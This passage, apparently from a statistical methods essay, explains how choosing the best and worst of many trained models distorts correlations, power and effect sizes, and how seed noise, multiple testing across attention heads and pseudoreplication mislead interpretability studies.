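The wider spread that inflates the correlation also makes a linear relation easier to detect. The standard error of a slope, which is how much the slope would vary from sample to sample, equals the standard deviation of the scatter around the line divided by √(N × variance of the score), where N is the number of models measured. McClelland says that the number of cases and the variance trade off exactly, so a sample with twice the variance estimates the slope as precisely as one with twice as many models.

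Ten models from the outer 2.5 percent of a pool are therefore about as informative as 56 random ones. With a true correlation of 0.30 and the usual 5 percent significance threshold, ten random models would detect the relation about one time in seven, while ten extreme models would detect it slightly more than half the time. That is a large improvement for the same work, but the test is still unreliable.

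Preacher and colleagues simulated this benefit for true correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and for samples of 24 to 480 cases, with 10,000 samples in each condition. At every sample size, the outer quarters gave more power than the outer thirds, and the thirds gave more than the full range. The advantage was greatest in small samples. When the true correlation was zero, the share of significant results stayed near the expected 5 percent.

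De Haas (2018) ran a similar simulation in *How to Enhance the Power to Detect Brain–Behavior Correlations With Limited Resources*, in which a researcher gives 180 people a cheap behavioral test and scans the brains of the 30 with the most extreme results. For a correlation of 0.3, this design had about the same power as scanning 100 randomly chosen people. The formula gives a similar result, because u² is 3.54 when 15 people are taken from each end of a group of 180, and 30 × 3.54 is 106. At German prices, the additional behavioral tests cost €1,200, while the 70 additional scans would have cost €22,680. A laboratory that can score models automatically but needs weeks to analyze one's internals is in much the same position. De Haas accepts that the design inflates the effect size and recommends it for finding out whether a relation exists, not how large it is.

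### How many models to keep in each tail

If the relation is linear and the number of measurements is fixed, choosing more extreme models is always better. This no longer holds when the size of the pool is fixed and the researcher can measure as many of its models as seems useful, because smaller tails put the two groups further apart but leave fewer models in each, which makes the averages less certain.

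Feldt (1961), in *The use of extreme groups*, found that a t test, the standard test of a difference between two averages, has the most power when each tail contains about 25 to 27 percent of the pool. The best share changes little with the strength of the correlation. Fowler gives 27 percent for a correlation of 0.10 and 23 percent for 0.8.

When the relation is weak, the result is easy to derive. The groups lie 2ρh/p apart and the uncertainty of that difference shrinks with the square root of pN, so the strength of the test depends on h²/p, which is largest at p = 0.27. Taking 27% of the pool from each end gives a much stronger test than splitting it at the median, even though the median split uses every model. Many models in the upper half score almost the same as many in the lower half, and they mostly add scatter to the comparison.

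A t test discards information because it treats all the models in a group as if they had the same score. Alf and Abrahams (1975), in *The use of extreme groups in assessing relationships*, kept the scores of the selected cases and calculated a correlation from them. They found this more powerful than comparing the averages of extreme groups or calculating the correlation from a full-range sample of the same size.

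The next table shows how much information about the slope each choice preserves, as a percentage of what measuring the whole pool would give. The figures follow from the formulas above, assuming normal scores and a weak relation.

| Share kept in each tail | Actual scores kept | Two averages only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 64% |
| 33% | 98% | 79% |
| 27% | 95% | 81% |
| 25% | 93% | 81% |
| 10% | 65% | 62% |
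| 2.5% | 28% | 27% |

The column for two averages peaks at Feldt's 27 percent. *Splitting a Predictor at the Upper Quarter or Third*, by Gelman and Park, reports a consistent result: comparing the outer quarters or thirds is 80 to 90 percent as efficient as a full regression when the predictor has a normal or uniform distribution. Keeping the actual scores does better in every row, but the advantage nearly vanishes in the smallest tails. The scores of the five best of 200 models differ little from each other compared with how far they are from the five worst, so using the scores within each group adds little.

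In a pool of 200, Feldt's rule would mean measuring 54 models at each end. A researcher can justify measuring only five at each end by the resources each measurement takes, but not as the most powerful way to use the pool. The loss of power from smaller tails can still be worth accepting. In Fowler's example, an employer with 80 employees wants to know whether a new test is related to job performance, and the true correlation is 0.36. Testing the top and bottom 30 percent gives a power of 0.84, while testing only the top and bottom 10 percent gives 0.71 with a third of the testing.

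All this assumes that scores are normally distributed, but the scores of trained models are often skewed by some very poor runs. Fowler simulated nine distributions, some of them strongly skewed or prone to outliers, and found that the best share was about the same for all except the uniform distribution, where somewhat smaller tails did best. For weak relations in some of the other distributions, power barely changed over a wide range of shares.

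### Discarding models that are already measured

Post hoc subgrouping inflates the correlation just as much, but it reduces power instead of increasing it. Preacher and colleagues cite a proof by Alf and Abrahams that removing cases cannot increase the power to detect a correlation if the scatter is equally large at all scores.

Keeping only the extreme models enlarges the standardized effect but weakens the test, and the test gets weaker as the researcher discards more models. Dropping the middle third of the pool loses only 2 percent of the information about the slope, because models near the average score add little to it. Keeping only the best 5 and worst 5 of 200 models loses 72 percent. If the true correlation is 0.30, a test on all 200 models would be significant 99 times in 100, while a test on those ten would be significant only slightly more than half the time.

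Comparing smaller, more extreme groups sometimes gives a more significant result. Fowler describes a 1954 study in which Kendall gave an anxiety questionnaire to 93 people and had clinicians evaluate the highest and lowest 27 percent. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.083). When Kendall compared only the highest and lowest 13 percent, the p-value was 0.001, although this discarded more than half of the evaluated cases. Fowler suggests that the skewed distribution of anxiety scores may explain this. Another possibility is chance, since each new cut-off is another opportunity to find a significant difference, and the published p-value does not account for the extra attempts.

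### The denominator depends on the pool

Correcting for the selection gives the correlation in the pool, but that correlation depends on how much the researcher made the models in the pool vary. Suppose two laboratories study the same kind of classifier, and each analyzes every model it trains. In both, each additional point of accuracy goes with one point less damage under ablation, and the scatter around that line has a standard deviation of 3 points. The first laboratory varies only the random seed, so its models' accuracy has a standard deviation of half a point. The second also varies the learning rate and gets a standard deviation of 3 points. The first finds a correlation of −0.16, and the second finds −0.71.

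The 200 classifiers discussed earlier form a pool like the second laboratory's, so selecting the five best and five worst widened the spread of scores again. Failed runs can also widen the spread without anyone planning it. In the largest PolyPythias models, two failed runs raised an R² to 0.99.

The choice of cases can also make an effect look too small. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models treat people differently according to the race and gender their names suggest. The models rated invented job applicants, borrowers and patients, and each profile appeared under six kinds of name with everything else unchanged. The researchers initially led with the share of the variance in ratings that the names accounted for, which was at most 0.74 percent. They stopped because the strength of the profiles, which they had chosen themselves, accounted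 for 77 to 100 percent of the variance. In their view, dividing by a total variance they had deliberately made large would make any effect look negligible.

If applicants' names contribute a variance of 1, random variation between repeated answers contributes 9 and the profiles contribute 90, the names account for 1 percent of the total variance. If the applicants were nearly identical, their profiles would contribute almost no variance, and the same effect of names would account for about 10 percent.

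Morla and colleagues now lead with two other figures for the four hiring tests in which the names made a statistically significant difference. The gap between the highest- and lowest-rated groups was 1.44 to 2.67 points on a 100-point scale, and the standard deviation of the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the random variation between repeated answers. The gap in points is easier to apply to another set of profiles, for the same reason that a raw slope is. The comparison with random variation also has a denominator, and the ratio can become very large when that denominator is close to zero. One of their models gave nearly the same rating every time, so in one test the differences between its ratings were 17 times what random variation would produce. The researchers marked that ratio as uninformative.

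Changing the spread of scores can enlarge or shrink a correlation, but it cannot reverse its sign when the relation is a single straight line. Changing the mix of models can reverse the sign. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports the correlation between results on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. It was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, but −0.64 among the 188 models with more detailed results, many of them well known.

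Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. But when they hold size constant, the correlation is still −0.63 among the 188 models and +0.32 across the 3,502 leaderboard models whose size they could determine. Something besides size must matter, and they suggest it is how the 188 models were selected or trained.

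## When the ranking of models is mostly noise

The formulas for choosing the extremes treat each model's measured score as exact. But a test set is only a sample of the inputs a model could face, and some models score well because the sample happens to suit them. That luck helps them reach the top of the ranking but doesn't carry over to the next test. When retested on new examples, the top scorers will on average score closer to the middle, and the bottom scorers will improve. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

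Its size depends on the reliability of the score, which is the share of the score's variance that reflects real differences between models and not measurement noise. For roughly normal scores,

expected new score = average + reliability × (old score − average).

With a reliability of 0.5, a model that scored 4 points above average should score 2 points above average on a new test. Reliability is also the expected correlation between scores on two test sets of the same size.

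Preacher and colleagues simulated two measurements of each of 1,000 cases. When the measurements correlated at 0.90, about 76 percent of the cases in the top or bottom quarter the first time were in the same quarter the second time. At 0.80, the figure was 69 percent. Smaller tails are less stable. With normal scores and a correlation of 0.90, only about 59 percent of the cases in the top 2.5 percent (5 models in 200) would stay there on the second measurement.

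### 60,000 runs of one image classifier

To measure how much of a trained image classifier's score was luck, researchers need to test it on new images, because it gives the same answers whenever it sees the same ones. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, got new images by splitting the CIFAR-10 test set into two halves of 5,000 images.

Jordan trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times at each of four training lengths, changing only the random seed. The longest runs, at 64 epochs (passes through the data), averaged 94.42 percent accuracy on the full test set, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. The best of these runs scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. A few passed 95 percent, making over 10 percent fewer errors than the average run.

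The advantage did not carry over to the second half of the images. If scores were normally distributed, the best quarter of runs on the first half must have beaten the average there by roughly 0.26 points. On the second half, the same runs beat the average by 0.02 points. The single best run on the first half did no better than average on the second.

The same holds for individual images. In one pair that Jordan examined, 36.2 percent of runs classified the first image correctly and 60.7 percent the second. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97 percent of runs would classify both correctly, and 21.83 percent did.

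### Separating real differences from luck

Jordan also estimated how much the runs differ in their real error rate, meaning the rate over all the images that the test set might have contained. Let n be the number of test images and ε_i the share of runs that get image i wrong. If mistakes on different images were unrelated, like separate coin flips, the variance of the test error between runs would be

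V_luck = (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i).

If some runs are really better than others, a run that gets one image right is slightly more likely to get the next one right too. These links between images add to the variance. Jordan proved that the excess, after a tiny rescaling, is an unbiased estimate of the variance of the real error rate:

V_real = n/(n − 1) × (V_observed − V_luck).

After 64 epochs, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess corresponds to a real standard deviation of 0.033 points. The reliability is therefore 0.033² / 0.149², or about 0.05.

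This estimate and the split-half result agree only roughly. A real standard deviation of 0.033 would give the top quarter a lead of about 0.007 points on the second half, not the 0.02 points in the split-half result. A lead of 0.02 points would imply a reliability near 0.14. Either way, more than four fifths of the variance in the ranking is noise.

The calculation requires only a record of which examples each run got right, so any lab that has scored a pool can do it. With 200 runs instead of 60,000, the estimated reliability has a standard error of about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish a reliability of 0.05 from 0.9, but not from 0.2.

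Jordan showed that in tasks with two classes, luck contributes a variance of about the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. With 1,000 test examples and 10 percent errors, this gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The formula assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, which means, for example, that about 30 percent of the examples that 30 percent of runs assign to a class belong to it. The formula matched the observed spread very closely in 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10.

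The formula fails for at least one set of fine-tuned models. On a film-review task with 873 test sentences, the best BERT run of Dodge and colleagues had an error rate of 4.9 percent, so the formula predicts a standard deviation across runs of at least 0.53 points, but the actual figure was 0.28. Runs that start from the same pretrained model probably share many of their mistakes, so their scores vary less by chance.

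### Five best and five worst of 200 such runs

Suppose a researcher trains 200 of Jordan's 64-epoch classifiers and compares the five best with the five worst. The groups' average scores will differ by about 0.70 points, or 70 images in 10,000. If the reliability is 0.05, the real difference is about 0.03 points, or 3 images in 10,000.

About three in ten of the "best" runs would really be worse than the average run. If the researcher picked one run at random from each group, the "worst" one would be the better classifier almost a quarter of the time. Even with a perfect ranking, the top five runs would be only 0.15 points more accurate than the bottom five.

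A larger pool widens the gap between the best and worst models without making the ranking more reliable. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with 10,000 seeds. The scores ranged from 89.01 to 90.83 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, partly because the spread stayed constant once training converged.

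Neither observation supports that conclusion. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with this standard deviation would span about 1.8 points whether or not the differences were real, and a constant spread does not mean that the same seeds would score best on other images. Picard did not test the best seeds on fresh data. The paper still rightly warns that researchers who report one run can mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

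Jordan gives another reason to doubt that some seeds are inherently better than others. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 before training for 128 epochs changed the network's predictions on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with a 5.19 percent difference between two runs with different seeds.

### Noise in the ranking weakens a real relation

Now suppose that real accuracy has a correlation of 0.30 with an internal measure whose own errors have nothing to do with the test images. Random errors in either quantity weaken the correlation, according to a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

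observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the internal measure).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.30, the internal measure is exact, and the score has a reliability of 0.05. Noise in the score then lowers the correlation across the pool to 0.07. Keeping only the best and worst models raises it, by the range formula in the previous section, but only to 0.16. The next table shows both steps for the same true correlation.

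| Reliability of the score | Correlation in the whole pool | Correlation among the 5 best and 5 worst of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

One of the two biases inflates the correlation and the other shrinks it. At a reliability of 0.20 they happen to cancel, so comparing the extreme groups gives the right correlation. A reader who doesn't know the reliability cannot tell whether a published correlation is too large or too small.

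Noise also shrinks the raw slope, which selection alone leaves unbiased. The slope describes how the internal measure changes with the *observed* score. If damage under ablation falls by one point for each additional point of real accuracy, it falls by only 0.05 points for each additional point of observed accuracy when the reliability is 0.05.

Noise in the ranking also reduces statistical power. At a reliability of 0.05, a comparison of ten models from the ends of the ranking detects a correlation of 0.30 about 7 percent of the time, compared with just over half the time with an exact score. The same test would give a false positive 5 percent of the time if there were no relation. Reaching 80 percent power would take more than 300 models from the outer tails, which requires a pool of over 6,000. A null result from such a comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the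 internal property matters.

Unreliable scores shrink differences between groups as well as correlations, though some researchers have believed that only correlations are affected. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, quote several papers that make this mistake and use simulations to correct it. They divided simulated people at the median of a noisy score, or separated the most extreme 10 percent from everyone else, and compared the groups on a second measure. For moderate correlations, Cohen's d shrank in almost the same proportion as the correlation. They did not simulate two tails with the middle removed, but noise shrinks the difference there for the same reason, by putting some cases in the wrong group.

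A researcher who checks reliability only on the selected models will overestimate it. Preacher and colleagues explain that dropping the middle of the range increases the real variance but leaves the error variance unchanged, so the scores look more reliable without being any more accurate. If scores on two test sets correlate at 0.50 across a pool of 200 models, they will correlate at about 0.81 among the five best and five worst models on the first test set.

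### Noise that the score and the internal measure share

So far, luck in the score has not affected the internal measure. It can do so if the researcher computes both on the same test examples, because the luck depends on those particular examples. The best and worst models can then appear to differ on the internal measure when there is no real difference.

Suppose that switching off a set of units lowers the accuracy of each of the same 200 classifiers to 74.42 percent, and that the researcher's internal measure is the accuracy lost.

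| Images used for the ablation | Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for the ranking | Five best | 94.77 | 74.42 | 20.35 |
| Same as for the ranking | Five worst | 94.07 | 74.42 | 19.65 |
| New | Five best | 94.44 | 74.42 | 20.02 |
| New | Five worst | 94.40 | 74.42 | 19.98 |

On new images, ablation lowers the accuracy of the best and worst networks by almost the same amount. On the ranking images, the best networks seem to lose 0.70 points more than the worst, which might suggest that good networks depend more on the units removed. But the accuracy before ablation is part of both the score and the loss, so luck that raises it increases both.

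The direction of the error depends on how the researcher defines the measure. The area under an ablation curve grows with accuracy, so the same luck would make the best networks look *more* robust. A probe that predicts the correct class from the activations could also be misleading, because a network that happens to get a borderline image right has probably represented it in a way that makes the probe more likely to get it right too.

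When the measure is a loss of accuracy, this artifact should be no larger than the gap in scores between the groups. If runs score within a point of each other but their losses differ by 10 points, the difference needs another explanation. Ranking the models on one set of examples and measuring them on another removes the artifact. Measures that use no test examples, such as the average size of the weights, do not have it.

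### Pools in which the ranking is real

Jordan's result for the 64-epoch classifiers does not hold for all training. The same method gives very different reliabilities elsewhere:

| Training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated real standard deviation (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
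| ImageNet classifier, 100 epochs | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

Short training leaves real differences between runs because some have progressed further than others. BERT-base and BERT-large, a smaller and a larger version of the same design, were each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The 15 percent of BERT-base runs that scored highest on the validation examples beat the average by only 0.09 points on the test examples. Picking the best of many BERT-base runs would therefore gain almost nothing, but picking the best BERT-large run does produce a better model.

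Jordan attributes the difference to instability in BERT-large, whose test accuracy varied by more than 15 points. Failed runs like those described earlier probably caused this variation, so the reliable ranking may mostly separate failed runs from successful ones.

Real differences also appear when the test data differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings instead of photographs. The real standard deviation was 0.257 points, over seven times that on ordinary test images. The scores of Yang and Park's language models on new combinations of cities also varied widely, which may be another example.

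A ranking can be real on one shifted test and still not measure general quality, because the best models on one such test are mostly not the best on another. A run's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch accounted for only 0.1 percent of the variance in its accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions. The figure was highest, at 14 percent, between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many drawings.

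Training settings also affect how reliably models can be ranked. When Jordan doubled the learning rate of the CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.5, its best value, to 1.0, the standard deviation on the test set rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated real variance increased fivefold. Well-tuned training thus tends to produce runs that are hard to rank. A pool with varied learning rates, like the 200 classifiers of Morcos and colleagues, can probably be ranked much more reliably, but its best and worst models also differ in how they were trained.

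### Seeds and repeat tests in newer models

Large language models' scores can vary a lot between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds, which scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. They estimated the error from the choice of 1,000 test questions at ±3.4 points, so the low score is probably a real difference, while the order of the other two is noise.

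The low run left out the requested answer line on 41 percent of questions, while the other two left it out on 10 and 3 percent. Three runs are also too few to measure the spread. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95 percent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even so, the repeat runs led the researchers to withdraw five conclusions they had drawn from smaller differences between single runs.

Robot evaluations have a source of noise that image classifiers do not, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of robot policy (models that turn camera images into arm movements) to put a ball in a basket. Cowling tested twelve of the models twice on the same ten arrangements of the balls. A model's two scores differed by 2 successes out of 10 on average, and 40 of the 120 outcomes changed. If each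 outcome were random, with the model's success rate as its probability of success, we would expect 44 to change.

Cowling then compared the spread between models trained with different seeds with the spread between repeat tests, on a scale where independent random draws would give 1. For the policy π0.5, the spread was 1.3 between models and 1.4 between repeat tests, so there is no sign that the models differed. For Diffusion Policy, it was 3.0 between models and 2.2 between repeat tests, which implies a reliability of roughly 0.27. One Diffusion Policy model scored 7 out of 10 when its rival scored 3, then scored 2 in a repeat test six days later.

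The clearest real difference between models again came from a failure. Four seeds of a third policy, SmolVLA, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 attempts after training on 200 demonstrations. The arm never started moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of those attempts, respectively. When it did start, the four models seemed to succeed at similar rates, though there were too few attempts to be sure.

### Were the best seeds really better?

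Cowling also noticed that one seed of a fourth policy, ACT, did worse than the other three seeds, with 19 successes in 50 attempts compared with 27 or 28. A test for differences between the seeds gave p = 0.03, but Cowling declined to claim an effect, partly because the seed had stood out only after the results were in.

The same problem affects the eight tests in which Dodge and colleagues compared their best and worst seeds for BERT-large. In their appendix, they discuss whether the runs were independent, equally variable and normally distributed, but not that they had picked the two seeds because they were furthest apart.

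Even when 25 seeds are equally good, the highest and lowest averages typically differ by 3.9 standard errors. That difference is large enough to be statistically significant in a test meant for two seeds chosen in advance.

A simple correction multiplies each p-value by the number of pairs the researchers could have picked. There are 300 possible pairs among the 25 seeds on each small task and 105 among the 15 seeds on the larger film-review task.

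| Task | Starting weights: reported p | Corrected | Data order: reported p | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.000002 | 0.0006 | 0.0083 | 1 |
| Entailment | 0.00028 | 0.08 | 0.0032 | 0.96 |
| Grammar | 0.0070 | 1 | 0.011 | 1 |
| Film reviews | 0.033 | 1 | 0.000013 | 0.001 |

Two of the eight differences clearly survive this correction. A third, for starting weights on the entailment task, is borderline because the correction is slightly too strict.

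Better evidence comes from using the same starting weights on all four tasks, which works like a retest. Seed 12 ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last. If the rankings were unrelated across tasks, the chance that any of the 15 seeds common to all tasks would do this well is about 0.2 percent, whether one adds or multiplies the ranks. Some starting weights therefore do seem to help BERT-large, perhaps by making a failed run less likely.

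On the paraphrase task, which had the smallest p-value of all, the choice of starting weights accounts for at most about 10 percent of the variance in scores, even though the best and worst seeds differ with a p-value of two in a million. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.061 across all runs and 0.058 among runs with the same starting weights.

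## Few models, many internal measures

Even if the ranking is reliable, no run has failed, and the models differ only in their seeds, comparing the five best with the five worst can greatly exaggerate the difference between them. Ten models give a very uncertain estimate, and researchers tend to publish the large estimates. A neural network also has thousands of parts to measure, and a few will separate any two groups of five by luck.

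### What a significant result means with five models in each group

In a t test with n models in each group, the test statistic t depends on the observed Cohen's d:

t = d × √(n/2).

When five models are compared with five others, t has to reach 2.31 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so d has to reach 2.31 / √2.5 = 1.46.

Suppose the true d is 0.79, the earlier figure for the top and bottom quarters of a pool in which the score and the internal measure correlate at 0.30. This roughly describes the five best and five worst of 20 runs. A study that estimated d at exactly 0.79 would not find a significant difference. Significant results in the right direction overstate the difference by a factor of at least 1.46 / 0.79 = 1.8, and about 2.5 on average. The table shows how this changes with larger groups, assuming the internal measure is normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

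| Models in each group | Smallest significant d | Chance of a significant result | Average d among significant results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (from a pool of 20) | 1.46 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 10 (from 40) | 0.94 | 39% | 1.3 |
| 20 (from 80) | 0.64 | 68% | 1.0 |
| 50 (from 200) | 0.40 | 97% | 0.8 |

Statisticians call this exaggeration the significance filter. *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) attributes it to selective attention to significant results, not to the test itself. With five models in each group, four out of five studies find nothing significant. If those studies stay unpublished, readers see only the significant results.

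The filter adds to the inflation from choosing the extremes. In the same pool, the true d between the upper and lower halves is only 0.49, so someone who took a published d of 2.0 as the usual difference between better and worse models would overestimate it about fourfold. Taking the five best and five worst of 200 runs raises the true d to 1.46, but this is almost exactly the threshold for significance, so nearly every significant result would still be an overestimate.

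*The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) proves that significant estimates are too large on average, whatever the true effect size, and that the relative exaggeration shrinks as power rises. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) reports that at 13 percent power, significant estimates average about 2.9 times the true effect.

Such ratios slightly overstate the filter's effect because they ignore the signs of the estimates they average, so an estimate of −0.3 counts as 0.3. *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* gives the example of a true d of 0.2 and a power of 10 percent. The ratio is then about 3.5, but it would be 1.4 even if every study were published.

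### Simulations from research on a speech illusion

In the McGurk effect, a person hears one speech sound while watching a speaker's lips form another, and perceives a third. Researchers have reported large differences in how often this happens to people of different cultures, genders and psychiatric diagnoses, typically in studies with about 18 people per group. Magnotti and Beauchamp (2018), in *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated*, tested how far such reports can be trusted. They drew simulated samples from real data on a large group of students, setting the true rate of the illusion at 45 percent in one population and 55 percent in the other.

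With 150 people in each group, 67 percent of the simulated studies were significant, and their average difference was 13 points instead of the true 10. With 15 people in each group, only 13 percent were significant, and their average difference was 30 points. This threefold exaggeration is close to the theoretical figure of 2.9 for the same power. The difference had the wrong sign in 3 percent of the significant small studies. The exaggeration was worst when the true difference was small. With a true difference of 5 points and ten people in each group, significant studies averaged over 35 points, more than seven times the true value.

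Nine published studies comparing children with and without autism found differences ranging from 45 points less susceptibility in autism to 10 points more, with a median of 25 points less. The largest study, with 76 children, found a difference of only 3 points. Magnotti and Beauchamp calculate that if the true difference is close to that, significant studies of the usual size would report about 28 points. Other researchers had attributed the disagreement to differences in age or stimuli. Chance and the significance filter are a simpler explanation, though this explanation depends on trusting the largest study.

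### Searching 144 attention heads

So far the researcher has compared the groups on a single measure, but many interpretability studies search a whole network for whatever distinguishes the groups. They often examine the attention heads, components that each carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. GPT-2 small, a commonly studied language model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in total. If no head truly differs between the good and bad models, testing each one at the 5 percent level will still produce about seven significant differences.

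These can look very convincing. If the heads are independent and there are no real differences, the largest d among the 144 will typically be about 2.4. One or two heads may even perfectly separate the five good models from the five bad ones.

Ten models can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. If the internal measure is unrelated to the score, all 252 splits are equally likely, and two of them put the five highest values in one group. Each head therefore has a 2/252, or about 0.008, chance of separating the groups perfectly. This is also the smallest two-sided p-value that a permutation test can give, because the test compares the real split with all the possible ones.

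The Bonferroni correction, used earlier for BERT's best and worst seeds, also protects against a search like this. With 144 heads, it lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. A permutation test comparing five models with five others can't reach that threshold, however large the difference. The next table shows how many models the test would need to reach it. GPT-2 small also has 36,864 neurons in the layers between its attention heads.

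| Measures searched | Expected false positives at 0.05 | Expected perfect separations, five against five | Models needed in each group to reach the corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 4 |
| 144 heads | 7 | 1.1 | 8 |
| 36,864 neurons | 1,843 | 293 | 12 |

A t test can reach the corrected threshold because it assumes normal distributions and extrapolates far into their tails, where ten models are too few to check that assumption. For 144 heads, the test requires an observed d of about 3.75. A head with a true d of 0.79 would pass about 3 times in 1,000, and would then appear to differ at least 4.7 times as much as it really does. The correction removes false positives but increases the exaggeration in the results that remain. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* reports the same trade-off in brain imaging, where researchers test many thousands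 of locations.

Another kind of permutation test does work with ten models. The researcher relabels the models in all 252 ways and records the largest difference among all the heads each time. If the largest difference under the real labels exceeds nearly all of these, the search as a whole is significant, with a p-value that can be as low as 0.008. Because the test compares a head's difference with the largest that chance produces among 144 heads, only a very large difference is likely to pass.

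*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 brain-imaging demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people. When they analyzed the scans without correcting for multiple tests, they found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, the researchers checked many directions in each layer for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several of the correlations were nominally significant, even though the randomized network had learned nothing.

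Correcting for multiple tests would remove those results, but it would not help with a second experiment in the paper, which trained probes for the same property on the real BERT and on 100 randomized copies. Probes on every layer of the real model did much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized copies. Random layers apparently preserve enough information about the words for a probe to succeed. A large effect can therefore be real but unrelated to what a model learned.

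### Head 7 in one run is not head 7 in another

Searching head by head also assumes that a given head has the same function in every model. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the same function may appear in different places in models trained from different seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the preceding word or word fragment in nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, the family of language models that includes the PolyPythias runs.

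These heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but their positions varied. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. A researcher who compared the same numbered head across these runs would often be comparing unrelated components. The added variation would hide real differences, though it would not produce extra false positives. Trott instead used the strongest attention of this kind anywhere in the network, which can be compared between runs.

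Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how well attention heads can be matched between seeds. They trained models of 26 designs, running each two-, four- or eight-layer design 50 times and each 12-layer design 5 times. They compared each head's attention patterns over 100 prompts with those of the heads in the same layer of every other run, then averaged the highest similarity from each run. In an eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Choosing the best match favors high values, so the true agreement in the middle layers may be weaker than 0.70 suggests.

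Both studies sampled multiple models, which is necessary for a claim about good and bad models. Bali and colleagues also found that changing how training limits the size of the weights made heads in the deeper models much more similar between seeds, with almost no effect on performance. The combined signal that all the heads contribute to was more stable than the heads themselves, so measures of that signal would be easier to compare between groups than measures of single heads.

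### The model is the unit of analysis

An ablation study may test each model on thousands of prompts or remove its units in hundreds of random orders. This gives a great deal of data, but there are still only ten models. Suppose that the true ablation losses of the models in a group have a standard deviation of 4 points, and that using a single random order adds an error with the same standard deviation. With n models and m orders for each, the standard error of the group's average is

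√((4² + 4²/m) / n).

| Models in the group | Orders for each model | Standard error of the average (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.53 |
| 5 | 10 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.26 |

Measuring each model on more orders makes its value more precise but does not reduce the differences between models. With five models, the standard error would be 1.79 even with infinitely many orders. Twenty models with one order each give a smaller standard error, with 20 measurements instead of 5,000.

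Simulations by Magnotti and Beauchamp show the same limit in people. To detect a 10-point difference with 80 percent power, a study needed 450 people if each saw one stimulus 10 times. Showing it 1,000 times reduced the number only to 405. Using 16 different stimuli reduced it to 205, presumably because people's reactions to one stimulus are a poor guide to their reactions to others. In model comparisons, too, varying the prompts is likely to help more than repeating the same ones.

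A more serious mistake is to enter every measurement into the test as if it came from a separate model. With five models in each group and ten orders per model, the test would treat the data as 100 independent observations. In the example above, the test would give a significant result about 40 percent of the time when the groups do not differ.

This mistake is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) illustrates it with a million data packets from a single network simulation, which amount to one experimental unit "observed a million times". To avoid the mistake, the paper recommends finding the level at which the experiment independently redraws its conditions, which in simulation studies is usually the seed. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) contains an example from interpretability, in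 which treating 64 overlapping subsamples of the data as independent pushed p-values far below 0.05.

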